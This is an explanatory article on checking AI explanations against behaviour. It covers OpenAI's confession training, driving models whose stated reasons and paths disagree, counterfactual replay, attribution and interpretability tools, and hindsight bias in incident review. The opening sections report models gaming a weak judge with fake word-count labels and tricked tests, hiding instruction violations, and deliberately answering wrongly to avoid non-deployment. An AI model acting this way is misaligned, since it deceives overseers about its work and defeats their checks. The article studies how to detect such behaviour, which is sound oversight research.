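They expect models to confess honestly because telling the truth is usually easier than lying convincingly. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them earns more reward on average. In its confession, the model might have a 50 per cent chance of getting away with a denial, but if it can point to the trick, the judge may accept an admission 90 per cent of the time. Admitting the trick would then earn more reward on average than denying it.

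OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its length, and the judge often accepted the label. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet they became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures to follow the instructions.

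On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of all cases. The share of violations it concealed or missed depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be 11 per cent if it broke them in 40 per cent of cases, and 44 per cent if it broke them in only 10 per cent.

The method also worked when the model had written no reasoning before its answer. This matters for fast systems, which may have no time to write any. A confession states whether an answer followed instructions, and the model can often tell by rereading the instructions and the answer. Barak and colleagues suggest that the model may also draw on the internal values behind its original answer. They have not yet tested this by comparing confessions about a model's own answers with confessions about another model's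 answers. When Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison with explanations, those written by other models did nearly as well as the model's own.

A model cannot confess to a mistake it has not noticed, and OpenAI found that most missed violations came from honest confusion. For example, an agent that misreads a server's name and isolates the wrong machine may report that it followed its instructions. The fixed format can also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about, which a model's stated reasoning sometimes reveals by accident. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept that used little computation and data.

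Confessions described actions better than reasons. In one test, the model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 per cent, and it sometimes answered questions wrongly on purpose. After confession training, it often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it was trying to stay below the limit. In tests of whether a hint had influenced an answer, a monitor that read the confession often did worse than one that read the stated reasoning.

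### How a driving language model produces text and a path

A driving language model receives camera images, data on the car's recent movement and sometimes a navigation instruction. It then writes text, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side", and produces a series of points for the car to reach over the next few seconds, which form its path.

The path can depend on the text in different ways. AutoVLA writes the path as a continuation of the text, choosing each movement from a fixed list. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, a separate network gradually turns random noise into a path, guided by the main model's internal values. ORION passes its planner an internal summary instead of the words.

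In all of these designs, the text comes before the path, so it could influence the path. But the model still has the camera images when it produces the path, and the designs don't require it to use the text.

### Changing the stated reason

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested whether the reasons that driving models write affect the paths they produce. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, they kept the images the same and altered the model's written reason, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right". They then had the model produce a new path and measured the average distance between matching points on the old and new paths.

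A model may react to any unfamiliar wording, even if the meaning is the same. The researchers therefore also gave each model a harmless rewording of its reason and subtracted that effect:

effect of meaning = (shift after changing the meaning) − (shift after rewording)

In Alpamayo-1.5, reversing the decision in the text moved the path by 0.64 m more than rewording the text did. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 m, so the text had about 19 per cent of the cameras' effect. The 0.64 m difference was the largest that a change of meaning produced in any of the four models.

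| Model and test data | Effect of deleting the reason | Effect of rewriting the decision |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 8% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 10% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | About zero |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | About zero | 19% |

The percentages are shares of the camera effect, calculated from measurements by Manalu and colleagues. Removing the text changed the paths of AutoVLA and ORION more than replacing it with text of the opposite meaning did. Replacing the reason with meaningless dots also changed their paths more than rewriting the decision did. For these two models, the presence of ordinary text seems to matter more than its content.

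Even a model whose driving always matched its text would score well below 100 per cent on some of these edits, so the low percentages do not by themselves prove that the stated reasons have no effect on the models' driving. A car that moves slightly right instead of slightly left should change its path by only a metre or two, while a car that loses its cameras may go almost anywhere.

### Saying left and going right

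The researchers also made a simpler comparison that needed no altered text. In scenes where a model's stated plan was to move left or right, they checked which side its path ended on. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched its stated plan in 71 of 155 scenes, slightly less than the half expected by chance. Alpamayo-R1's matched in 59 of 121 scenes, and AutoVLA's matched in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset and 66 of 74 in the other.

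Bends in the road could explain some of the mismatches, because a car that nudges right on a left-hand bend still ends up to the left of where it was pointing. But if the statements had much influence on the path, paths after "left" should still differ on average from paths after "right". In Alpamayo-1.5, the typical path after "left" ended 1 cm from the typical path after "right". In AutoVLA, the endpoints were 7 m apart.

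AutoVLA looks trustworthy on this test alone, but rewriting its decision affected its path only 8 to 10 per cent as much as the cameras did. Its text and path probably agree because both depend on something else, such as the images or the navigation instruction. If the car turns left because the route goes left, a sentence about turning left will be accurate even if the path never depended on that sentence. Changing Alpamayo-1.5's text moved its path more than changing AutoVLA's did, but its unedited text was useless for predicting which way the car would go.

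The team also edited objects out of the images. When they removed the object a model had given as its reason, the new text no longer mentioned it in any of the cases they examined. The path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. Without the truck, its text described a nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. A reviewer who read only the text would have concluded that the model's decision had changed with the scene.

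### Understanding a scene and driving through it

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that understand the causes in a scene drive better. It put 7,285 questions about recorded traffic scenes to 13 models, ten built for driving and three for general use. The questions distinguish between objects that affect the car now, objects that could soon affect it, and objects that are only visible. At a junction, for example, a green light may be the reason the car keeps going, a pedestrian at the kerb would matter only if they stepped out, and a parked car may not matter at all.

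The best model, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, while guessing would give 45.8 per cent. Four driving models did worse than guessing, though unreadable answers counted as wrong. Driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points below the general models they were built from, so training them to drive seems to have reduced their ability to answer such questions.

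Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with the error in the predicted path (r = −0.1). UniDrive-VLA had the smallest path error but came seventh on the questions. However, 13 models are too few to show that the two abilities are unrelated, since the result is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The questions test whether a model understands a scene, not whether it can explain its own path.

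Chembu and colleagues tested this more directly on a single scene by replacing the models' reasoning with texts that called for conflicting manoeuvres. Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change, and another model, OpenREAD, also kept its path as long as it received the images. In the KAIST experiments, however, changing the text did change Alpamayo-1.5's path on average. A single scene can show that a model's text sometimes has no effect on its path, but not how often this happens.

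### Training the text and the path to agree

In July 2026, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tried to fix such mismatches in training. They had a driving model write a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre before it produced the path. A second model, called Pinocchio, then checked five links:

- whether the description fits the images
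- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the manoeuvre follows from the justification
- whether the path carries out the manoeuvre
- whether the path also fits the justification

The last check catches a path that fits the named manoeuvre but not the reason for it. For example, the justification might be that the car needs to slow down behind a cyclist, while the named manoeuvre is only "keep lane", which a car can do at full speed.

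Training rewarded the driving model for passing these checks as well as for predicting an accurate path. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, all five links held in 61.4 per cent of cases, compared with 43.4 per cent after training on path accuracy alone. The average path error rose about 4 per cent, from 4.17 m to 4.32 m. A simpler method, which rewarded reasoning that matched an expert's, reached 57.5 per cent with a slightly smaller path error, so the five checks added only about four percentage points.

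Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the labels for training Pinocchio and also judged the final results. The improvement may therefore partly reflect text that fits Gemini's criteria for consistency. On 100 examples, Gemini's judgements matched those of the majority of four human judges 87 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the link.

The researchers also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. They counted how often a model mentioned the hazard, planned a suitable path and connected the two. Their model did all three in 7.6 per cent of scenes (about five), against 4.6 per cent (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about two scenes.

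Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful model would pass all five checks if the judge made no mistakes. They also point out that a model can pass without being faithful, because it can write a perfectly consistent account and still compute the path without using it. Training for agreement could therefore produce more models like AutoVLA, whose text usually matches the path but has little influence on it. To find out, engineers would have to change the trained model's stated reason and see whether the path changes.

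## Testing an explanation by running the decision again

In *counterfactual replay*, engineers rerun the same system on the recorded inputs with one thing changed, to see whether the action changes. This is the most direct check on a stated cause, because the result depends on what the system does rather than how someone reads the record. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who claims an agent failed because of something in its history should run such a test. A person or model that only reads the finished transcript cannot tell a cause from something that happened alongside it.

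### The procedure

1. Restore the exact version of the software that acted, with its settings and the inputs it received.
2. Run it unchanged several times and confirm that it repeats the action.
3. Turn the explanation into a prediction, such as "without the pedestrian, the car would not have braked".
4. Remove the pedestrian and leave everything else as it was.
5. Run the edited version as often as the unedited one.
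6. Do the same for rival causes, and for an edit that should make no difference.
7. Report how much each edit changed the rate of the action, and how uncertain that figure is.

Some explanations fail at the third step. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) calls a claim directly verifiable if running the model on some concrete input would show whether the claim is true. "The car braked because a pedestrian stepped off the kerb" is directly verifiable, because a tester can edit the pedestrian out of the recording and run the model again. "The car braked out of caution" is not, because caution isn't something in the recording that a tester can edit.

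Engineers should test rival causes because a driving model may have learned the wrong cue. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) notes that models trained to imitate an expert driver respond to things that accompany the expert's actions rather than to what caused those actions. If the expert often slowed beside parked vans because people stepped out from behind them, the model may brake for the vans themselves. To check, engineers should rerun the decision without the van, as well as without the pedestrian.

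Engineers can change one thing in an agent's run in several ways. Suppose an agent isolated a server after reading a message that wrongly said the server was infected. Engineers can correct the message, replace it with neutral text of the same length, or keep the wording and attribute it to a different source. They can also insert the message into a run where it never appeared. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which relabelling the source of an identical wrong claim caused a change of 23 to 93 percentage points in how often models explicitly corrected it.

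### Thirty replays of one braking event

In a version of the invented awning case from the first section, the car's software gives a pedestrian as the reason for braking. Engineers then replay the recording 30 times unchanged, 30 times without the pedestrian and 30 times without the awning's shadow.

| Recording | Car braked | Drop in braking rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29 of 30 (96.7%) | | |
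| Pedestrian removed | 27 of 30 (90%) | 6.7 points | −8 to 23 points |
| Shadow removed | 3 of 30 (10%) | 86.7 points | 66 to 94 points |

The textbook interval for a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, each measured over n runs, is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

The margin is 12.5 points for both edits, which gives intervals of −6 to 19 for the pedestrian and 74 to 99 for the shadow. This formula is unreliable when rates are close to 0 or 100 per cent. If the car had braked in all 30 unchanged replays and in none of the edited ones, the margin would be zero. The table therefore uses Newcombe's method, which combines a separate interval for each rate and works better with small samples.

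If the explanation were correct, the car would hardly ever brake without the pedestrian. The replays rule out a drop of more than about 23 points, so the explanation is false as a claim about what the braking depended on. The reviewer can conclude that the shadow was necessary for most of the braking in this scene, with this version of the software, but not that the pedestrian had no effect. With 300 replays of each recording and the same rates, the textbook interval for the pedestrian would be about 3 to 11 points, which would indicate a small but real effect.

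As in the original case, the missed pedestrian is a more urgent problem than the false explanation. She was still there in the 27 replays in which the car drove on. Another 30 replays with her removed as well would show whether she had anything to do with the three remaining stops.

The intervals describe only the variation between replays of one recording. Engineers would have to test with other recordings to find out how often the same fault would appear on other streets.

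### When either of two causes is enough

Removing one thing at a time can miss a real cause. Suppose security software isolates a computer if it detects a known malicious file or a login with a stolen password, and this time it detected both. If we remove either one and run the decision again, the software still isolates the computer, so the test identifies neither as a cause.

| Malicious file | Stolen login | Computer isolated |
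|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Yes |
| Removed | Present | Yes |
| Present | Removed | Yes |
| Removed | Removed | No |

A reviewer who removed only one factor at a time would find that neither removal changed the decision, and might conclude that the software had isolated the computer for no reason. The braking example could have had the same problem if the pedestrian and the shadow had each been enough to make the car brake. The replays without the shadow rule this out, because the pedestrian alone rarely made the car brake.

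Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, show the problem in a simulated car that a neural network steers around obstacles. In one crash, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough to reproduce the collision on an otherwise empty track. The car still crashed when only obstacle 3 was removed from the full track, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 were also enough to cause the collision. Removing 1 and 3 together prevented it. The factors that are enough to reproduce a failure can therefore differ from the factors engineers need to remove to prevent it.

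Yaacov and colleagues also measure a cause's *degree of responsibility*. They find the smallest set of causes that includes it, changes the outcome when removed, and has no unnecessary members, then divide 1 by the set's size. The file and the login each score 1/2. If the software had required both before acting, removing either would have changed the outcome, and each would score 1. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide credit between an agent's interacting steps. Shapley values average a cause's effect over every order in which the causes could be added. They give each cause 1/2 in both situations, so an engineer cannot tell from them whether one repair is enough.

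Testing every combination of obstacles quickly becomes impractical, since nineteen obstacles have 524,288 possible subsets. Yaacov and colleagues first remove obstacles at random to estimate which matter most, then search in that order. This took between 52 and 2,305 simulation runs, depending on the track and the number of obstacles.

### Getting the same system back

A replay can differ from the original event because engineers failed to restore part of the original state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random, and replayed the task several times from each one. The replays agreed with each other in all 24 states. But they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers.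 Once the researchers stored that position, every replay matched the original.

Engineers should therefore compare a replay with the original record, because replays that leave out the same thing will agree with each other. They should also compare more than the outcome, because the final score was the same in all of these runs and checking it alone would have missed the differences.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code of 71 failed agent tasks. Only 42 matched the original in printed output, database changes and test results. When they reset the random number generator before each step, 68 matched. Most of the extra 26 had differed only in printed text, so when they compared just the database changes and test results, resetting the generator added only four matches. The text could still matter in a live rerun, because an agent reads it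 before deciding what to do next.

Some runs cannot be replayed exactly. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports exact replays for 70 of 94 coding-agent runs. The researchers excluded the others instead of patching them, because continuing a run from a different state would test a different history.

Even with everything restored, a language model may choose differently on each run. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compared three runs of an agent on each of 50 invented data problems. All three runs reached the same decision in 84 per cent of cases, but used the same sequence of tools in only 26 per cent. A reviewer who reports that an agent "repeated its behaviour" should therefore say whether they compared decisions or tool sequences, and over how many runs. The number of runs matters because an agent that makes one choice 90 per cent of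 the time and another 10 per cent will make the same choice in all of three runs 73 per cent of the time, but in all of eight runs only 43 per cent of the time.

Driving simulations can also vary from run to run. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes 30 runs of an identical simulation that gave different results even without sensor noise. The simulator's programs ran in parallel, so small differences in computing time changed the outcome, and the steering calculation was not fully repeatable either. Repeating the runs helps account for this variation, but it can be slow. In *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), scenarios in the driving simulator CARLA took about 13 minutes each. At that rate, the 90 replays in the braking example would take almost 20 hours.

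Because of this variation, a corrected run that succeeds does not prove that the correction helped. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, had language models diagnose failed office tasks by replacing one of the agent's actions and letting the agent continue on its own. As a control, they restored the same moment and replayed the agent's original action. When they did this from randomly chosen steps, the agent still succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time. In one case, the agent succeeded in none of five runs with the proposed correction, but in three of five with its original action.

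### Changing only one thing

Editing a pedestrian out of a video is harder than deleting a line from a log. *SparseWAM* (2026) warns that image-editing models can fail silently by leaving the object partly visible, altering other road users or introducing visible artefacts. If the pedestrian's shadow remains in the edited recording, the car may brake for the shadow, and the reviewer will wrongly conclude that the pedestrian did not cause the original braking.

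Manalu and colleagues tested three tools for editing out objects that driving models had named as reasons for their decisions. Five people rated the edited images out of 5. The chosen tool averaged 4.61 and the others 3.65 and 3.40, probably because it also removed shadows, reflections and glare. The researchers still had to discard some edits, such as one that removed a car but left the red glow of its tail lights.

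Engineers can avoid image editing by deleting the pedestrian from the list of objects that the perception software passes to the planner. This edit is cleaner, but it tests only the planner, so it cannot reveal that the perception software mistook a shadow for an obstacle. Engineers must also edit every input that carries the same information. A car may have detected the pedestrian with both its cameras and its laser scanner, and an agent may have read about an alert in both a log and an email.

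A recording also stops being valid once the replayed system acts differently. If the edited car keeps driving where the original braked, the next recorded image shows the street from the wrong place. Engineers can use the recording to check whether the car would have started to brake, but they need a simulator to find out whether it would have hit her.

If an agent makes a request during a replay that it didn't make in the original run, there is no recorded response to give it. Khatchadourian therefore recommends deciding in advance how to handle such requests. Letting the agent query the live network makes the replay a different experiment, because the network may have changed since the original run. In a market, engineers can replay one firm's decision but not other traders' reactions to it.

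### Finding causes that nobody planted

CHIVE, a system described by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looks for the causes of odd behaviour without planting hints in the prompts. It works in four stages:

1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly taken from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. An investigating model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
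3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects 30 new answers for each edit in the main tests, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause.

In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B explained a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of its 30 answers misstated the range. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, 1 of 30 answers contained the error.

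Further edits tested other possible causes. The function alone produced the error 93 per cent of the time, so the rest of the script was not responsible. Replacing only "max" reduced the error rate to about 17 per cent, and replacing only "min" reduced it to about 7 per cent. The error therefore depended mainly on the two names appearing together, the opposite of the either-or case above.

CHIVE can also expose false reasons that a model gives for its choices. When a user asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14, it always picked *Phineas and Ferb* and wrote that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list. After the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers.

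An investigation costs roughly $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model, plus the cost of running the model under study. A cheaper investigating model can reduce those fees by more than 90%. A company can therefore examine one harmful action by an agent at little expense, provided that it can restore the agent's inputs.

To test predictions, Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a given edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, counted it as false if the change was at most 15, and excluded anything in between. In the braking example, the claim about the shadow would be true by these thresholds and the claim about the pedestrian would be false. But "false" would mean only that the measured change was small, since the interval for the pedestrian reached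 23 points.

The researchers treat the measured experiments as ground truth, but not the investigator's written explanations, many of which they expect to be partly wrong. For their tests, they also kept mainly behaviours with a concrete cause, so the results do not show that every odd action has a cause that a simple edit can isolate.

Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations helped predictors on patient records and similar data. When Karvonen and colleagues gave predictors the ordinary explanations of two untrained models, predictions did not improve. They suggest that the tasks may account for the difference, because they studied mistakes and unusual behaviour in open-ended answers.

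### Attribution methods

Attribution methods, which compute the scores described in the first section, can produce a heat map over a camera image in moments. Researchers have known for years that some of these maps reflect the model poorly, so a map is not a reliable substitute for a replay.

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, which destroyed what the models had learned. The saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image influenced a classification, should then have changed completely. Maps from some methods did, but those from several popular methods looked much the same as before. These maps mostly traced edges in the image, so they could look convincing whatever the model had used.

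Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone can also deliberately make an attribution method produce a misleading explanation. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, query a model on many artificially altered inputs. The researchers built a classifier that discriminated by race on real cases but applied a harmless rule whenever an input looked artificial. Most of the queries triggered the harmless rule, so the explanations could hide the discrimination.

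Attention is another common source of scores. It is the set of weights that determine how much information many modern networks take from each part of the input. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, compared attention with the effect of removing each object in more than 80,000 simulated driving scenes. Attention worked well on straight single-lane roads. At junctions and on multi-lane roads it was less accurate, missing some objects that changed the car's plan and highlighting others that had little effect.

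The test included a check for noise. Listing the same objects in a different order could change the planned speed by up to 2.0 m/s or the path by up to 1.5 m in 99 per cent of cases, so the test counted an object as relevant only if removing it had a larger effect. This threshold prevents false findings but hides smaller real effects. Removing objects one at a time also has the either-or problem. If two cars side by side both block the road, removing one may change nothing, and the test would count both as irrelevant even if attention had correctly highlighted them.

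The form of an attribution also matters. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, put attributions into words and tested whether they helped another model predict three small models' answers to new questions about the same passage. Naming the most influential sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, while naming individual words changed it by about one point at most. Explanations the models wrote after answering added 3 to 4 points, while reasoning they wrote before answering added 18 to 24. Reviewers can best use an attribution as a list of things to remove in a replay, preferably whole objects or sentences.

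### Tools that read a model's internal states

Other tools try to explain a decision from the values inside the network. Karvonen and colleagues tested three:

- an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal values
- a *natural-language autoencoder*, which writes a description of an internal state
- a *sparse autoencoder*, which splits an internal state into separate features, each with a short label

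Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It could also query one of the tools up to five times. On 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, it scored 0.814 without tools and 0.808 to 0.812 with them, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The tools also did not help on a second model or when GPT-5.5 made the predictions. When Gemini 3.1 Pro made them, the natural-language autoencoder lowered the score from 0.793 to 0.654.

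The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that an edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely linked them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal connection in three of the 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour. The descriptions could also mislead the predictor. In one case, Gemma requested data for a streaming channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned, because it had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

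All three tools had helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to have a hidden quirk, such as keeping a secret word. Such narrow training leaves unusual content in the model's internal states, so an investigator could find the secret by looking for a concept that was active inside the model but absent from the conversation. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is often something in the prompt, such as a parameter name, so it does not stand out.

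One test of such a description is whether a second network can rebuild the internal state from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also points out that a description can pass this test and still be wrong about what the state does, just as a wrong label on a key can still help someone find the right key. To check what the state does, engineers have to change it and watch the output.

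Karvonen and colleagues did not let their tools make such changes, because that would have come close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to predict. Their result therefore applies only to tools that read internal states, and only to cases that an edit to the prompt could settle. Developers most want these tools for questions that no simple edit can isolate, such as whether a model behaved well because it had detected a test. In those cases, nobody has an independent answer to check the tools against.

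## Judging the action without being misled by its outcome

A replay can show that a car braked for a shadow, but not whether the car should have braked. A reviewer has to judge that, usually knowing how the event ended and often after reading the system's own reason for acting. Both kinds of information can distort the judgement, even if every recorded fact is correct.

### Knowing how it ended

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiment. People read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a sentence giving the outcome, which was different for each group. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four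 outcomes had been.

People who had read no ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 per cent on average, while those who believed the British had won put it at 57.2 per cent. Across all the events and endings, learning of an ending raised its estimated chance by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Both true and false endings had this effect.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Readers rated the relevance of the fact that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats at 5.8 out of 7 if they believed the British had won, and at 4.1 if they believed the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that a car hit a child may pick out a half-visible shoe in one camera image as an obvious warning, although the image also contains dozens of shapes that turned out to be irrelevant.

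FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's work, with 890 people, and two failures. Researchers also disagree about whether people can set aside what they know about an outcome. Fischhoff found that people who tried to answer as if they didn't know the outcome still overestimated what they would have predicted. But in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people's average estimate fell from 59 to 49 per cent when the instructions asked for a judgement in foresight. Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome may therefore help, but hiding it from them is safer.

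*Outcome bias* can lead people to rate a decision lower because it turned out badly, even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8 per cent of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. The students knew the risk in both versions, so his death was not evidence that the decision was worse. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the same bias.

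Experts also judge an action more harshly when its outcome is worse. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave anaesthetists pairs of cases that differed only in how badly the patient was hurt. The anaesthetists rated the care as appropriate 31 percentage points less often when the injury was permanent than when it was temporary.

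An outcome can still be fair evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result may be informative if the decision-maker knew facts that the reviewer does not. A complete decision log largely removes this reason for relying on the outcome, because the reviewer can see what information the system had. Outcomes also matter when there are many of them. If half the servers that an agent isolated turn out to be healthy, the threshold is probably too low, though a single healthy server is only weak evidence about the decision to isolate it.

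### Explanations that raise confidence

An explanation can make people trust an answer whether or not it is right. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of product reviews and answer law school admission questions with advice from an AI. People were more likely to accept the advice when it came with an explanation, even when the advice was wrong.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth tested whether explanations from GPT-4, an older language model, helped 28 people predict its answers. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, the model's answer and a related question, and guessed how the model would answer the related question. They guessed again after reading the model's explanation of its first answer.

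Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. With about 700 guesses in each round, a gain that small could be due to chance. Everyone saw the explanations in the second round, so some of the extra confidence may have come from thinking about the question twice.

The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the second question, but a persuasive detail irrelevant to that question could mislead people. For example, one participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and inferred that the model would classify police work as dangerous. Some people abandoned a correct guess in such cases.

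Language models gained much more from the explanations than people did. A stronger model improved by about 15 percentage points on average, and a weaker one by about 30. A company that tests its explanations on a language model may therefore overestimate how much they help its human reviewers.

### People also give false reasons

People who act fast and explain themselves later have similar problems. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it.

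Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour using general beliefs about what causes such behaviour, so an outsider could give much the same reasons. Language models may be similar, since Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from other models were about nine tenths as useful as a model's own.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials they secretly swapped the photographs, handed participants the one they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. Some justified the choice with details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. The participants believed the reasons they gave.

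One could argue that if we accept such accounts from people, we should not demand more from machines. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) concludes that people do hold robots to a higher standard than themselves. The argument is right that people also give false explanations, and that replacing an automatic system with a person would not guarantee true ones.

But serious investigations check what people say too. In Tempe, investigators compared the operator's account with data from the car's tablet and a streaming service's records. With a machine, they can often go further and replay the decision, whereas a driver can't face the same moment again without remembering the crash. A false explanation also matters more when the same fault may be in thousands of cars.

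We can therefore reasonably demand better evidence for a machine's reason than for a person's, without also demanding that it drive better than a person. But if nobody kept the inputs or the software version, the machine's account is no easier to test than a person's, and the company that failed to keep them should not benefit from the missing records.

### An order that protects the judgement

Reviewers can avoid many of these errors by controlling when they see each piece of information:

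1. *Prepare the file.* Someone who will not judge the case removes everything that happened after the action, including alerts that had not yet arrived. The file keeps the raw camera images separate from what the software detected in them.
2. *Judge the situation.* The reviewer writes down how likely a danger was and what the system should have done within its limits.
3. *Judge the action.* The reviewer learns what the system did and rates it.
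4. *List rival causes.* For each one, the reviewer notes what evidence would count against it. Only then does the reviewer read the system's own explanation.
5. *Reveal the outcome.* The reviewer may change the rating, but must keep the first version and say which new fact justified the change.

Reviewers who know that they see only actions that ended in disaster can guess the outcome even when it is withheld. The review should therefore include uneventful actions, chosen at random and presented in the same format. Reviewers can also compare the harmful actions with these. For example, if 16 of 20 collisions happened beside a double-parked vehicle, reviewers might think such vehicles were a cause unless they knew that 80 per cent of uneventful stops on the same streets also happened beside one.

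Uneventful actions can also contain serious faults. Waymo's robotaxis drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, and the company reported no collisions, so a review of crashes alone would have found nothing. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo deployed a software fix in November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked, in an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles. If a fault occurs in 1 per cent of uneventful actions, reviewers who examine 300 of them at random have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

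Reviews of software agents often start with a failed run. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers go through the screenshots and actions of failed runs and mark the "first consequential error", the earliest step that materially reduced the agent's chance of finishing the task. Marking the earliest error keeps them from blaming a late mistake that followed from an earlier one. But they have to estimate the agent's chances before each step while knowing that the run failed, and hindsight distorts that kind of estimate. They send ambiguous cases to a second review, but a second reviewer who knows the result could make the same mistake.

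Canale and Soulis tell the language models acting as reviewers that the agent failed, but not what the final check found. They also test each diagnosis, giving credit only if the rerun succeeds.

### After-action review for AI

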